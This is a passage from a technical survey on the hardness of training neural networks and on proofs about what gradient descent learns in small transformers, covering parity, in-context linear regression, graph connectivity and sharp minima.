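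If weights can be any real numbers, training may be harder than any problem in NP. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves that deciding whether some weights bring the error below a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For example, if a signal of 1 passes through a weight $x$ and then a weight $y$, with no nonlinearity in between, requiring an output of 1 forces $xy = 1$. Constraints of this kind, together with sums $x + y = z$, can express every problem in the class ∃ℝ. The solutions may be irrational numbers with no short description, so the usual way to show that a problem is in NP, which is to write down a solution and check it, may not work.

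Abrahamsen and colleagues caution that their result uses an architecture that is especially hard to train, concerns only the exact optimum, and assumes exact arithmetic. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removes the first limitation by proving ∃ℝ-completeness for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs.

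The assumption of exact arithmetic turns out to matter. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, limit the weights to rational numbers with a polynomial number of bits, and training ReLU networks is then NP-complete again. A bounded-optimal program runs on a machine with finite precision, so this is the more relevant result. (Deep networks whose units square their inputs fare much worse. In the worst case, even computing one specified bit of a gradient is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder.)

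Training can remain intractable even when the weights don't have to be optimal. Blum and Rivest cite a proof by Judd that training is still NP-complete for some networks if they only have to get two-thirds of the examples right. The cryptographic evidence on single ReLU units also concerns approximate learning.

### An optimum that no weights realise

A network can miss a known optimum because no choice of weights produces it or because the right weights are hard to find. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) make claims of both kinds about one layer of linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax.

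Each prompt contains $n$ example sequences of zeros and ones from the same Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The transition probabilities are new for every prompt and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network receives $r + 1$ states of each example and the first $r$ states, $x_1, \dots, x_r$, of one more sequence. It has to predict that sequence's next state, with squared error as the loss. Its prediction is

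$$\hat y = \sum_{j=1}^{r} (b^\top G\, a_j)\, x_j .$$

The vectors $b$ and $a_1, \dots, a_r$ contain the weights. Entry $(i,k)$ of the matrix $G$ is the share of examples that have a 1 at both position $i$ and position $k$.

The loss isn't convex in the weights, since $b$ and $a_j$ multiply each other. But $G$ is symmetric, so the weights affect the prediction only through the combinations $b_i a_{ij}$ and $b_i a_{kj} + b_k a_{ij}$. Ding and colleagues treat each combination as a free variable and collect them in a vector $X$. The prediction is linear in $X$ and the loss is strictly convex in $X$, so the problem becomes an ordinary linear regression. Its only minimiser is $X^* = H^{-1}h$, where $H$ contains the average products of the regression's inputs with one another and $h$ contains the average products of the inputs with the target.

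This enlarged space has $r(r+1)(r+2)/2$ dimensions, while the network has $(r+1)^2$ weights. For $r = 10$, the space has 660 dimensions and the network has 121 weights, so most points in the space don't correspond to any choice of weights.

Even with $r = 1$, the optimum can be out of reach. There are three combinations, and they satisfy

$$(b_1 + b_2 t)(a_1 + a_2 t) = X_1 + X_2 t + X_3 t^2,$$

so real weights exist only if the quadratic on the right has real factors, which requires $X_2^2 \ge 4X_1X_3$. With one example per prompt, and 0 and 1 equally likely as first states, $X^* = (\tfrac13, -\tfrac16, \tfrac12)$. Here $X_2^2$ is $\tfrac{1}{36}$ and $4X_1X_3$ is $\tfrac23$, so no weights realise it. The enlarged model reaches a loss of about 0.399, and the best the layer can do is about 0.411. The Bayes loss is about 0.236. The convex problem therefore gives a much better lower bound on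 the layer's best loss than the Bayes loss does, although it is still not exact.

Ding and colleagues give a formula for the best weights in this case and state it for any number of examples. But the formula contains the square root of $X_2^2 - 4X_1X_3$, so with equally likely first states it gives real weights only when each prompt has at least six examples. They also calculate $X^*$ for a case with $r = 2$. For either $j$, the combinations are the entries of a symmetric three-by-three matrix, whose determinant must be zero if weights exist. For $j = 1$, their numbers give a determinant of about 0.26, so again no weights realise the optimum.

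Their hardness theorem states that, given $X^*$, finding the weights $b$ and $a_j$ is NP-hard as $r$ grows. The proof places the equations in a broader family, $b^\top D^{(s)} a_j = X_s$, and chooses the matrices $D^{(s)}$ so that solving the system would answer an NP-complete question about separating two sets of points with two planes. In the attention layer, however, the equations above fix these matrices, and this case appears to be easy even though the broader family is hard. For each $j$, the combinations are the coefficients of the product $(b \cdot t)(a_j \cdot t)$, where $t$ is now a list of $r + 1$ variables. Such a product determines its two factors up to order and scale, so factoring one nonzero product leaves two candidates for $b$. For each candidate, the remaining equations are linear, and solving them either finds weights or shows that none exist, in polynomial time.

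So the paper's calculations support the claim that in some cases no weights realise the optimum, but its proof does not show that such weights are hard to find when they exist. The theorem also does not address the separate problem of finding the layer's best weights when it cannot realise $X^*$. In the paper's experiments, the performance gap between the trained layer and the enlarged model grows with sequence length, which could be due to the architecture, the training or both.

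### A gradient that barely depends on the target

Gradient training can also fail on problems that other algorithms solve easily. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) choose a random subset $S$ of the $d$ input bits. The target $h_S(x)$ is $+1$ if the number of ones within $S$ is even and $-1$ if it is odd. All inputs are equally likely, and there are $2^d$ candidate targets, one for each subset.

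Any two of these targets are orthogonal. Their product $h_S h_T$ is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of $S$ and $T$, so it equals $+1$ on half of the inputs and $-1$ on the other half, and its average is zero.

Take the loss $\tfrac12(N_\theta - h_S)^2$ and write $g_i$ for $\partial N_\theta / \partial \theta_i$, the rate at which the output changes with weight $i$. The population gradient for that weight is

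$$\mathbb{E}[N_\theta\, g_i] - \mathbb{E}[h_S\, g_i].$$

The first term is the same for every target. The second is the correlation between the target and $g_i$, a function that doesn't depend on the target. Since the targets are orthogonal and each has a mean square of 1, Pythagoras' theorem limits what the correlations can add up to:

$$\sum_{S} \mathbb{E}[h_S\, g_i]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[g_i^2].$$

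On average, then, each of the $2^d$ targets has a squared correlation of at most $\mathbb{E}[g_i^2]/2^d$. Summing over the weights gives

$$\text{Var} \le \frac{G^2}{2^d}, \qquad G^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[g_i^2],$$

where Var is the variance of the gradient over the random choice of target. For $d = 30$, its square root is at most $G/2^{15}$, or about 3 parts in 100,000 of $G$. If the gradients contain errors larger than that, training can hardly tell one target from another. The argument applies at any weights and in any architecture.

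In the paper's experiment, a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units stayed at chance accuracy at around $d = 30$, even after a reasonable amount of training. Fewer than a fifth of those units could compute any of the targets, so the best weights make no errors, and practically all of the trained network's loss comes from the training gap.

The examples contain enough information to identify $S$. Each labelled example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to $S$, and Gaussian elimination can usually find the subset from slightly more than 30 random examples.

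The theorem depends on $S$ being random. If the target is always the parity of all the bits, a designer can choose an architecture and starting weights to suit that target, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a recurrent network that learns it. The targets don't have to be parities, or even exactly orthogonal, since *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) proves a similar bound for classes of functions that are almost pairwise independent. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the argument to finite training sets and shows that learning becomes fast if the loss also rewards correct intermediate parities.

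### When gradient descent does learn parities

The bound applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs. The gradient on a single example, $(N_\theta(x) - h_S(x))\,\nabla N_\theta(x)$, contains the full signal from the label, but averaging removes nearly all of it.

Abbe and Sandon exploit this in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020). They show that stochastic gradient descent learns parities in polynomial time with small enough batches and carefully chosen starting weights, which do not depend on $S$. More generally, they prove that for any polynomial-time learning algorithm, stochastic gradient descent can do as well on some network, whose design and starting weights make the training steps carry out the algorithm. Nobody trains networks like this in practice, so the result doesn't explain why ordinary training works. But it rules out any proof that stochastic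 gradient descent fails on parities for every architecture and every choice of starting weights.

*Mixing Complexity and its Applications to Neural Networks* (Moshkovitz and Tishby, 2017) argues that networks cannot learn parities without exponentially many examples, because stochastic gradient descent keeps only the current weights and forgets past examples. But the theorem it uses covers only learners with less than about $1.25d$ bits of memory. For $d = 30$ that is 38 bits, barely more than one 32-bit weight, so the theorem does not apply to the network in the experiment above, which has thousands of weights.

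Parities also become easier when the subset is small. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained various standard networks on parities of $k$ out of $d$ bits and found that they succeed after $d^{O(k)}$ steps, which is close to the lower bound for methods that rely on noisy averages. With $d = 30$ and $k = 3$ there are 4,060 candidate subsets, and the same variance argument allows a signal of 1.6% of $G$, about 500 times the earlier figure. The loss stays flat for a long time and then falls abruptly, but Barak and colleagues show that the weights make steady progress during the flat stretch.

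The formula for the gradient also explains a more general limit. If a target has almost no correlation with any of the functions $g_i$ at the starting weights, the first step is practically the same as it would be for random labels. The same holds for each later step until training reaches weights where some $g_i$ correlates with the target. Until then, neither the weights nor the $g_i$ depend on the target. So if gradient descent ever learns the target, some function that training produced without using the target must predict it slightly better than chance.

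Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function only if a shallow network can approximate it at least weakly. Deep networks can easily express some functions on which shallow networks do no better than chance. Gradient descent won't find these functions under those conditions, even though they are in the deep network's feasible set.

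### Does learning escape intractability?

Some cognitive scientists use hardness proofs to question a common explanation of how people cope with intractable problems, which is that evolution or learning has given them good shortcuts. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that finding good shortcuts can itself be intractable, so this explanation may only move the difficulty to finding the shortcuts. The same objection applies to resource-rational analysis if it assumes that some process found the best use of limited resources.

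In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that samples pairs of situations and human behaviours and must return a program that matches the behaviour non-negligibly more often than chance. They argue that a tractable method for this would also solve a problem that is intractable under standard assumptions, and conclude that learning from data cannot practically produce human-like intelligence.

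*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. Even if learning is intractable for arbitrary distributions, it may be tractable for the ones that people produce. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to pick out those distributions. It would also have to account for the biases of particular learning systems, which may suit the data.

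The objection seems right, and it limits what any of these proofs show about natural data. The parity bound, for instance, assumes that every input is equally likely. If ones are more common than zeros, a parity over a few bits correlates with each of those bits, and gradient descent can use that correlation.

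## Proofs about what gradient descent finds in small transformers

Hardness proofs don't show whether gradient descent finds the best weights on a particular task. For a few small transformers and simple synthetic tasks, researchers have worked out what the best weights compute, which weights training reaches, or both. In the best-understood case, we can calculate the capacity gap and the training gap exactly.

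### Linear regression inside a prompt

In that case, the network does linear regression on examples in its input. Each prompt has its own hidden vector $w$, whose $d$ entries come from a standard normal distribution. The prompt lists $n$ examples, each a standard normal vector $x_i$ with its answer $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, followed by a new vector $x$, for which the network has to output $w \cdot x$. Because $w$ is new in every prompt, the network can't store it in its weights and has to infer it from the examples.

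The architecture is one layer of linear self-attention. Each token is a vector $x_i$ with $y_i$ attached, and $G$ is the sum of every example token times its own transpose. The layer predicts

$$\hat y = u^\top G M x,$$

where the vector $u$ and the matrix $M$ contain the weights.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, set these weights by hand so that the layer carries out one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples. (This is separate from the gradient descent that trains the layer, whose own weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt.) Starting from a guess of zero for $w$, one step of size $\eta$ on the squared error gives the prediction

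$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i \cdot x.$$

When they trained such a layer, its loss matched that of the gradient step, and its weights matched the hand-built ones up to rescaling.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that no choice of weights does better than one gradient step with the right step size. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves the same when the answers contain random noise.

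Symmetry explains the noise-free result. Replacing $w$ by $-w$ flips the correct answer and every $y_i$. The part of the layer's prediction that uses the products $y_i x_i$ flips too, while the rest, which uses products of inputs or squares of answers, stays the same. Since $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, the unflipped part is uncorrelated with the correct answer and can only add error, so the best weights remove it. What remains has the form $\big(\sum_i y_i x_i\big)^\top B x$, and a suitable choice of $u$ and $M$ produces any $d \times d$ matrix $B$. (In the Markov task that Ding and colleagues studied, the corresponding convex problem sometimes had a solution that no choice of weights could produce.) The loss is strictly convex in $B$, so it has one minimum. Rotating or reflecting all the vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged, so it must also leave the best $B$ unchanged. Only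 multiples of the identity matrix have this property, and they give exactly the gradient step above.

The expected squared error of a step of size $\eta$ is

$$L(\eta) = d - 2\eta d + \eta^2 d\,\frac{n+d+1}{n},$$

which is lowest at

$$\eta^* = \frac{n}{n+d+1}, \qquad L(\eta^*) = \frac{d(d+1)}{n+d+1}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $n = 20$, the best step size is 0.645, which gives a loss of 3.55. Predicting zero every time gives a loss of 10. Least squares gives a loss of 0, because 20 exact equations determine 10 unknowns. The layer can't compute least squares, because that requires inverting the matrix $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and the layer's output is only linear in the entries of $G$. The capacity gap is therefore 3.55.

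This gap depends on prompt length. With one example, even the Bayes-optimal predictor has a loss of 9, and the layer's best loss is 9.17. With ten examples, the Bayes loss drops to zero, while the layer's best is still 5.24. With a thousand examples, the layer's loss falls to 0.11.

Mahankali and colleagues also consider nonlinear targets. Even if a random neural network generates the answers, the best weights still perform one step of gradient descent for *linear* regression, because the architecture cannot use the nonlinear structure.

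If some entries of the $x_i$ vary more than others, the best weights use a different step size for each direction, which is called preconditioning. For two independent entries with variances 4 and 1, the best step sizes with 20 examples are 0.22 and 0.77. With unlimited examples, they would be the inverse variances, 0.25 and 1.

### Gradient flow reaches the optimum

The loss isn't convex, because $u$ and $M$ multiply each other, so training might not find the best weights. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient flow on the population loss does find them from suitable starting weights. All the weights start at zero except one number $u$, which starts at some $\sigma > 0$, and one $d \times d$ block $C$ of the merged key-query matrix, which starts at $\sigma$ times a positive semidefinite matrix of norm 1.

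If $C$ starts as a multiple of the identity, it remains one, and we can write it as $C = (v/\sqrt d)\, I$. The layer then takes a gradient step of size $\eta = uv/\sqrt d$. With half the squared error as the loss, training follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt d\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\eta^*}\right) v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \sqrt d\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\eta^*}\right) u.$$

These equations are nearly the same as those for the one-unit ReLU network described earlier, and again $u^2 - v^2$ stays constant. Here $u$ and $v$ both start at $\sigma$, so they stay equal and grow until $\eta = \eta^*$.

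The difference is that no ReLU can switch off. If $u$ and $v$ start with opposite signs and different magnitudes, the one with the smaller magnitude crosses zero, and training continues to the optimum. Training fails only if they start equal and opposite, in which case both shrink to zero and stay there.

Training also can't stall. Since $u$ and $v$ never fall below $\sigma$, the squared length of the gradient is always at least $4\sigma^2/\eta^*$ times the remaining excess loss, so the excess shrinks exponentially. Zhang and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind, known as a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, for general $C$ and unequal variances, provided $\sigma$ is small enough (below about 0.64 for $d = 10$ and $n = 20$). In the limit, the training gap is zero and the remaining 3.55 is all capacity gap.

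The same paper shows how narrow this optimality is. If every vector in a prompt is twice as long as those in training, least squares still gives the right answer, but with long prompts the trained layer's predictions are about four times too large. Training on varied data doesn't fix this. When each prompt draws its own variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1, gradient flow still reaches the best weights, but even with very long prompts the layer's predictions are on average only a third of the correct answer. With $d = 10$, the loss is 4.67 for prompts of 20 examples and falls only towards 3.33 as prompts get longer, so more examples can't close the capacity gap in this case.

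### Repeating a layer

If one layer can take one gradient step, $L$ layers can take $L$ steps, but the proofs for deeper models are weaker. Ahn and colleagues find the best weights of a two-layer model only after setting most weights to zero and requiring the rest to be symmetric. For more layers, they show that the weights implementing certain multi-step methods are critical points, where the gradient is zero or becomes arbitrarily small. Such a point may not be a minimum, and training may not end there.

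Looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, are easier to analyse because they have only one layer's weights. Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, gave the first convergence proof for attention models that learn several gradient steps. But *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the loss bound in this proof is proportional to $d^{5/2} L\, 4^L/\sqrt n$, while a single step achieves a loss proportional to $d^2/n$. With $d = 10$, two loops and a million examples, these expressions are about 10 and 0.0001. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the trained loop beats a single layer, although the loop may well do so.

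*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) shows, for a different task, that training can converge to a recognisable algorithm without finding the best weights. The model receives a matrix $X$ whose columns are unit vectors and a random unit vector $a$, and has to return the leading principal component, the direction in which $XX^\top$ stretches vectors the most. The power method finds this direction by repeatedly multiplying $a$ by $XX^\top$ and rescaling the result to length 1.

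With the weights that training produces, each pass through the layer computes $a + c\,XX^\top a$ and rescales it, where $c$ is a product of two weights. Training starts at $c = 0$ and drives $c$ to infinity. In the limit, the $a$ term becomes negligible and each pass is one step of the power method. The loss converges to the loss of $L$ exact power-method steps, which is positive.

That limit can be far from the best the architecture allows. Take seven vectors in three dimensions, arranged so that $XX^\top$ always stretches by factors of 3, 2 and 2 along three perpendicular directions, and rotate the whole arrangement at random for each input. The theorem covers this case. With $c = -\tfrac12$, one pass multiplies the component of $a$ along the leading direction by $1 - \tfrac32 = -\tfrac12$ and the other two components by $1 - 1 = 0$. Only the leading direction is left, so the loss is zero.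 But training a one-layer model lowers the loss only from 0.67, the value for a random guess, to about 0.55. Making $c$ slightly negative raises the loss at first, so training goes the other way. The entire 0.55 is a training gap. (With other stretching factors, the gap may be smaller.)

### Transformers that copy a simpler model

The best weights are easy to identify if another model, called the teacher, generated the answers and the transformer can imitate it. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study teachers that average the inputs at certain fixed positions, apply a matrix, and sometimes apply a ReLU. One example is a convolutional layer with average pooling. The transformer they train, called the student, is a single softmax attention layer whose attention scores depend only on position.

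After $T$ steps of gradient descent, the excess loss is proportional to $1/T$, with matching upper and lower bounds. The teacher is the best possible predictor, so the capacity gap is zero, and the training gap tends to zero as $T$ grows. If the teacher ignores some positions, however, no finite weights reach the optimum, because the softmax gives every position a positive share of the attention.

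### Connectivity and the choice of training graphs

In the previous examples, the training distribution was fixed. Changing it can determine which algorithm a transformer learns for graph connectivity, the task of deciding for each pair of nodes in a graph whether a path connects them.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analyse a simplified transformer that uses ReLU in place of softmax and appends each layer's output to the existing vectors. At the start, each node's vector marks the node itself and its direct neighbours. Two nodes attend to each other if their marked sets overlap. When each set contains every node within distance $r$, nodes up to $2r$ apart attend to each other. Each node then collects the marks of the nodes it attends to, which extends its reach to $3r$. The reach starts at 1, so after $L$ layers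 it is $3^L$, enough to determine connectivity in any graph whose diameter (the largest distance between connected nodes) is at most $3^L$.

Ye and colleagues prove that $3^L$ is also the limit if the weights can't be negative. Every such setting of the weights fails on at least one graph of diameter $3^L + 1$, though different settings may fail on different graphs. In their experiments, trained models were at least 99% accurate only for nodes up to 9 steps apart with two layers and up to 27 steps apart with three.

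Yet standard two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs did not learn this algorithm. They were almost perfect on new graphs from the same distribution, but almost never got an entire graph right when it consisted of two separate ten-node chains. Each chain has diameter 9, which is within the limit.

The reason is that the weights have two parts, called channels. One follows edges and carries out the algorithm above. The other sums over all nodes, whether or not edges join them. In a one-layer model, the second channel can score each pair of nodes in proportion to the product of their numbers of neighbours. This shortcut is useful on random graphs, where well-connected nodes usually belong to the same large component.

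The shortcut also gives positive scores to pairs with no path between them. When all training graphs are within the model's range, the first channel can handle every connected pair, and the errors on unconnected pairs push the shortcut's weights down. But for connected pairs beyond the model's range, only the shortcut can raise the score, so these pairs push its weights up. If there are enough of them, the shortcut dominates. Ye and colleagues found that removing out-of-range graphs from the training data made both the simplified and standard transformers learn the algorithm.

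The best weights for the training distribution may rely on the shortcut, so it should not be counted simply as a failure of training. The gradients in this analysis are slopes of the population loss, so where they strengthen the shortcut, it lowers the loss on that distribution. Restricting the graphs changes the task, and therefore changes which weights count as bounded-optimal. The failure on chains is also weak evidence about the training gap, because such chains are extremely rare among the random training graphs.

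### A minimum that ignores the previous symbol

Training can also get stuck when a one-layer transformer learns a task it can solve. One example is predicting the next symbol in a Markov chain of zeros and ones, where a 1 follows a 0 with probability $p$ and a 0 follows a 1 with probability $q$. Some transformers use weight tying, which means that the same weights turn symbols into vectors and turn the final vector into a prediction. *Attention with Markov* (2024) proves that if $p + q > 1$, a transformer with weight tying has a bad local minimum where it ignores the current symbol and always predicts a 1 with probability $p/(p+q)$, the long-run frequency of 1s.

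A three-parameter model suggests why tying matters. Its log-odds of predicting a 1 are $b + e\,a\,x$, where $x$ is the current symbol, $e$ the input weight and $a$ the output weight. If $p + q > 1$, a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0, so the coefficient $ea$ should be negative. Tying the weights sets $e = a$, so the coefficient becomes $a^2$, which can't be negative, and any small move away from $a = 0$ raises the loss. Without tying, $ea can have either sign, so some small move always lowers the loss. A full transformer layer has other weights that can reverse the sign, so better settings exist even with tied weights, but not immediately nearby.

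For $p = q = 0.8$, the stuck model predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability, so its loss (the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct symbol) is 0.69 nats per symbol. The layer can express the correct probabilities, which would give a loss of 0.50, so the training gap is 0.19.

In the paper's experiments, the untied model reached the global minimum. But untying the weights changes the architecture, so this comparison doesn't show that better training would have gotten the tied model there too. *Local to Global* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a one-layer transformer can converge to either a global or a local minimum, depending on the starting weights and the switching probabilities, and uses the exact conditions to recommend better starting weights.

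### What the positive proofs assume

The convergence proofs simplify both the network and its training. Most merge the key and query matrices into one, and several also merge the value and output matrices. With both pairs merged, the step size in the regression example was proportional to a product of two numbers rather than four. With four separate matrices, if every factor starts at 0.1, the slope for each is proportional to $0.1^3 = 0.001$ rather than 0.1, so training starts much more slowly.

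The proofs also often assume special starting weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, like Wu and colleagues, set whole blocks of weights to zero and start the blocks that matter with a convenient structure. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave other random starts to future work.

Most of the proofs also use the population loss, which rules out estimation error. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) instead studies limited data, with a number of examples proportional to $d^2$. It calculates the lowest error that any learning method could achieve when a random attention model generates the answers. An averaged version of gradient descent came close to this error in the paper's experiments, but there is no proof that it always does, and the formula for the lowest error comes from a non-rigorous method in statistical physics.

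Some proofs assume that layers are trained one at a time, and the order can determine whether training succeeds. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) train a one-head transformer to detect whether a string contains a particular symbol. One gradient step on the attention weights followed by full training of the output layer fails for some symbols, whatever the initial output weights. Training succeeds with one step on the output layer, then one on the attention weights, then training of the output layer to convergence. The output layer also learned first when they trained both layers together, but their proof doesn't cover joint training.

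### Why very wide networks are a different case

Other proofs show that gradient descent can reduce the training loss to zero if a network is wide enough. In a very wide network with suitable scaling, each weight barely changes during training. The output is then almost linear in the changes to the weights, which makes the squared loss almost convex.

These proofs typically require the width to grow with the number of training examples, so a larger dataset requires a different architecture. Bounded optimality is instead defined for a fixed architecture and concerns the loss over the whole distribution. A network wide enough to fit every training example also has no capacity gap on those examples, so reaching zero training loss doesn't show whether gradient descent would find the best weights for a network too small to fit them all.

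In the symbol-detection task with an alphabet of $d$ symbols, $d$ attention heads with fixed weights are enough, because each head can look for a different symbol and training only has to choose the right one. With infinitely many random heads, training the output layer becomes kernel regression, a convex problem. But Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that with fewer than a small multiple of $\sqrt d$ fixed heads, there is some symbol that no output layer can detect if its weights are not too large. A single head is enough if training can change its attention weights, which stay nearly constant in the wide-network theory.

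## How much of weight space good solutions occupy

Good weights can be so rare or so isolated that training never finds them. The standard example is PARITY over long strings. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down weights that let a two-layer transformer compute PARITY for strings of any length, but they failed to train transformers to do the same.

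### A PARITY transformer written by hand

Their network puts a special token in front of the string and gives its answer there. Suppose there are $n$ positions, numbered from 0, and $k$ ones. In the first layer, an attention head gives every position an equal share, so each position receives the average $k/n$. The encoding of position $i$ contains $i/n$, and a small ReLU network compares the two numbers. It outputs $1/n$ at the position where $i = k$ and zero everywhere else. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions, another favours even ones, and the network takes the difference between them. For even $n$, this difference is

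$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c > 0$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. It is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even, so the answer is always right. (Numbers like $k/n$ need more bits as strings get longer, so this doesn't contradict the AC⁰ bound for constant precision.)

But with 1,000 positions, the network gives the correct answer a probability of at most 0.5000005, so its loss is practically that of a coin toss. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, can fix this. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is their variance. With $\epsilon = 0$, it can magnify arbitrarily small differences, and Chiang and Cholak use it to bring the loss as close to zero as they like at every length. In practice, software sets $\epsilon$ to a small positive number to avoid dividing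 by zero, and the loss then approaches that of a coin toss as strings get longer.

The transformers they trained had the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings. None learned PARITY, and many other settings failed too. (The widths didn't quite match. With layer normalisation, the hand-written network uses vectors of 18 entries, and the trained ones had 16.)

The weight that multiplies the count of ones shows why these particular weights are hard to find. It should be exactly 1. If it is $v$ instead, the first layer marks the position nearest to $vk$. For a string with 500 ones, $v = 1.002$ moves the mark from position 500 to 501, and the answer flips. At $v = 1.004$ the mark is at 502, and the answer is right again. The loss therefore oscillates rapidly as $v$ changes, so its slope is almost no help in finding the correct value.

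Other weights might compute PARITY more robustly, such as those of the three-layer network described in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025). For long strings, however, the fragility is unavoidable because PARITY depends so strongly on every bit.

### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of bits that change the output when flipped individually. Three functions of three bits have different patterns of sensitivity. PARITY indicates whether the number of ones is odd, MAJORITY indicates whether there are more ones than zeros, and FIRST returns the first bit.

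| | 000 | 001, 010, 100 | 011, 101, 110 | 111 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MAJORITY | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the string 001, for instance, flipping either 0 changes the majority because the string then has two 1s, while flipping the 1 gives 000 and leaves the majority the same. With 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for PARITY, about 8 for MAJORITY and still 1 for FIRST.

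A transformer's raw output is a real number, so Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a version that also covers real outputs:

$$s(x, f) = \frac14 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i})\big|^2,$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. If the outputs are $+1$ and $-1$, this is again the number of flips that change the answer. The average over all strings of length $n$ is $\text{as}_n(f)$.

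### Why sensitive functions have sharp minima

Attention averages over positions, so flipping one of $n$ bits changes an average by only about $1/n$. To compute PARITY, the network has to turn each of these tiny changes into a complete change of answer. Large weights can supply some of the amplification. Layer normalisation can supply the rest, if the entries of a vector are almost equal and it divides by a very small number. Hahn and Rofin prove that

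$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[B(x)^2\big] \ge \frac{\text{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where $B(x)$ bounds the amplification by layer normalisation across all layers, $H$ is the number of heads and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. For PARITY, the right-hand side grows roughly like $\sqrt n$. For FIRST and MAJORITY it doesn't grow, so neither needs more amplification on average as strings get longer.

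This kind of amplification is easy to destroy. Suppose a vector's entries have a standard deviation of 0.001, so layer normalisation magnifies differences a thousandfold. A random change in the weights that shifts the entries by about 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 0.01, and the magnification drops to about a hundredfold.

To measure the effect, Hahn and Rofin move the weights $\theta$ a distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$ and average the squared change in the output $T_\theta$:

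$$S_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

If $S_{\rho,n}$ is large for small $\rho$, the minimum is sharp. The main theorem covers transformers whose vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as the transformer has layers, which is true of most real ones. For outputs of $\pm 1$, as $n$ grows and $\rho$ then shrinks to zero, $S_{\rho,n}$ is at least the limit of $\text{as}_n/n$, minus a correction that is tiny for wide vectors. For PARITY this limit is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. For FIRST and MAJORITY it is 0, so the theorem does not rule out flat minima.

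For any size of change to the weights, however small, there is a string length beyond which a change of that size typically ruins a PARITY network. At a fixed length, though, a small enough change usually does no harm. The theorem therefore describes what happens as strings get longer, and it gives no particular length at which training should fail.

In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, transformers trained on PARITY at lengths from 4 to 30 had minima that became steadily sharper with length. Minima for FIRST and MAJORITY were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little. These measurements include only the runs that converged, of which there were 39 for PARITY at length 25. In those runs, the sharpness rose abruptly when the loss fell to zero. So gradient training can reach a sharp minimum, at least at this length. Hahn and Rofin note that their theory concerns the shape of the loss, not the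 dynamics of training.

Sharpness also seems to affect which function a transformer learns when several fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin drew random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the full set of strings, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones. New transformers fitted to the learned functions had flatter minima than those fitted to the true functions.

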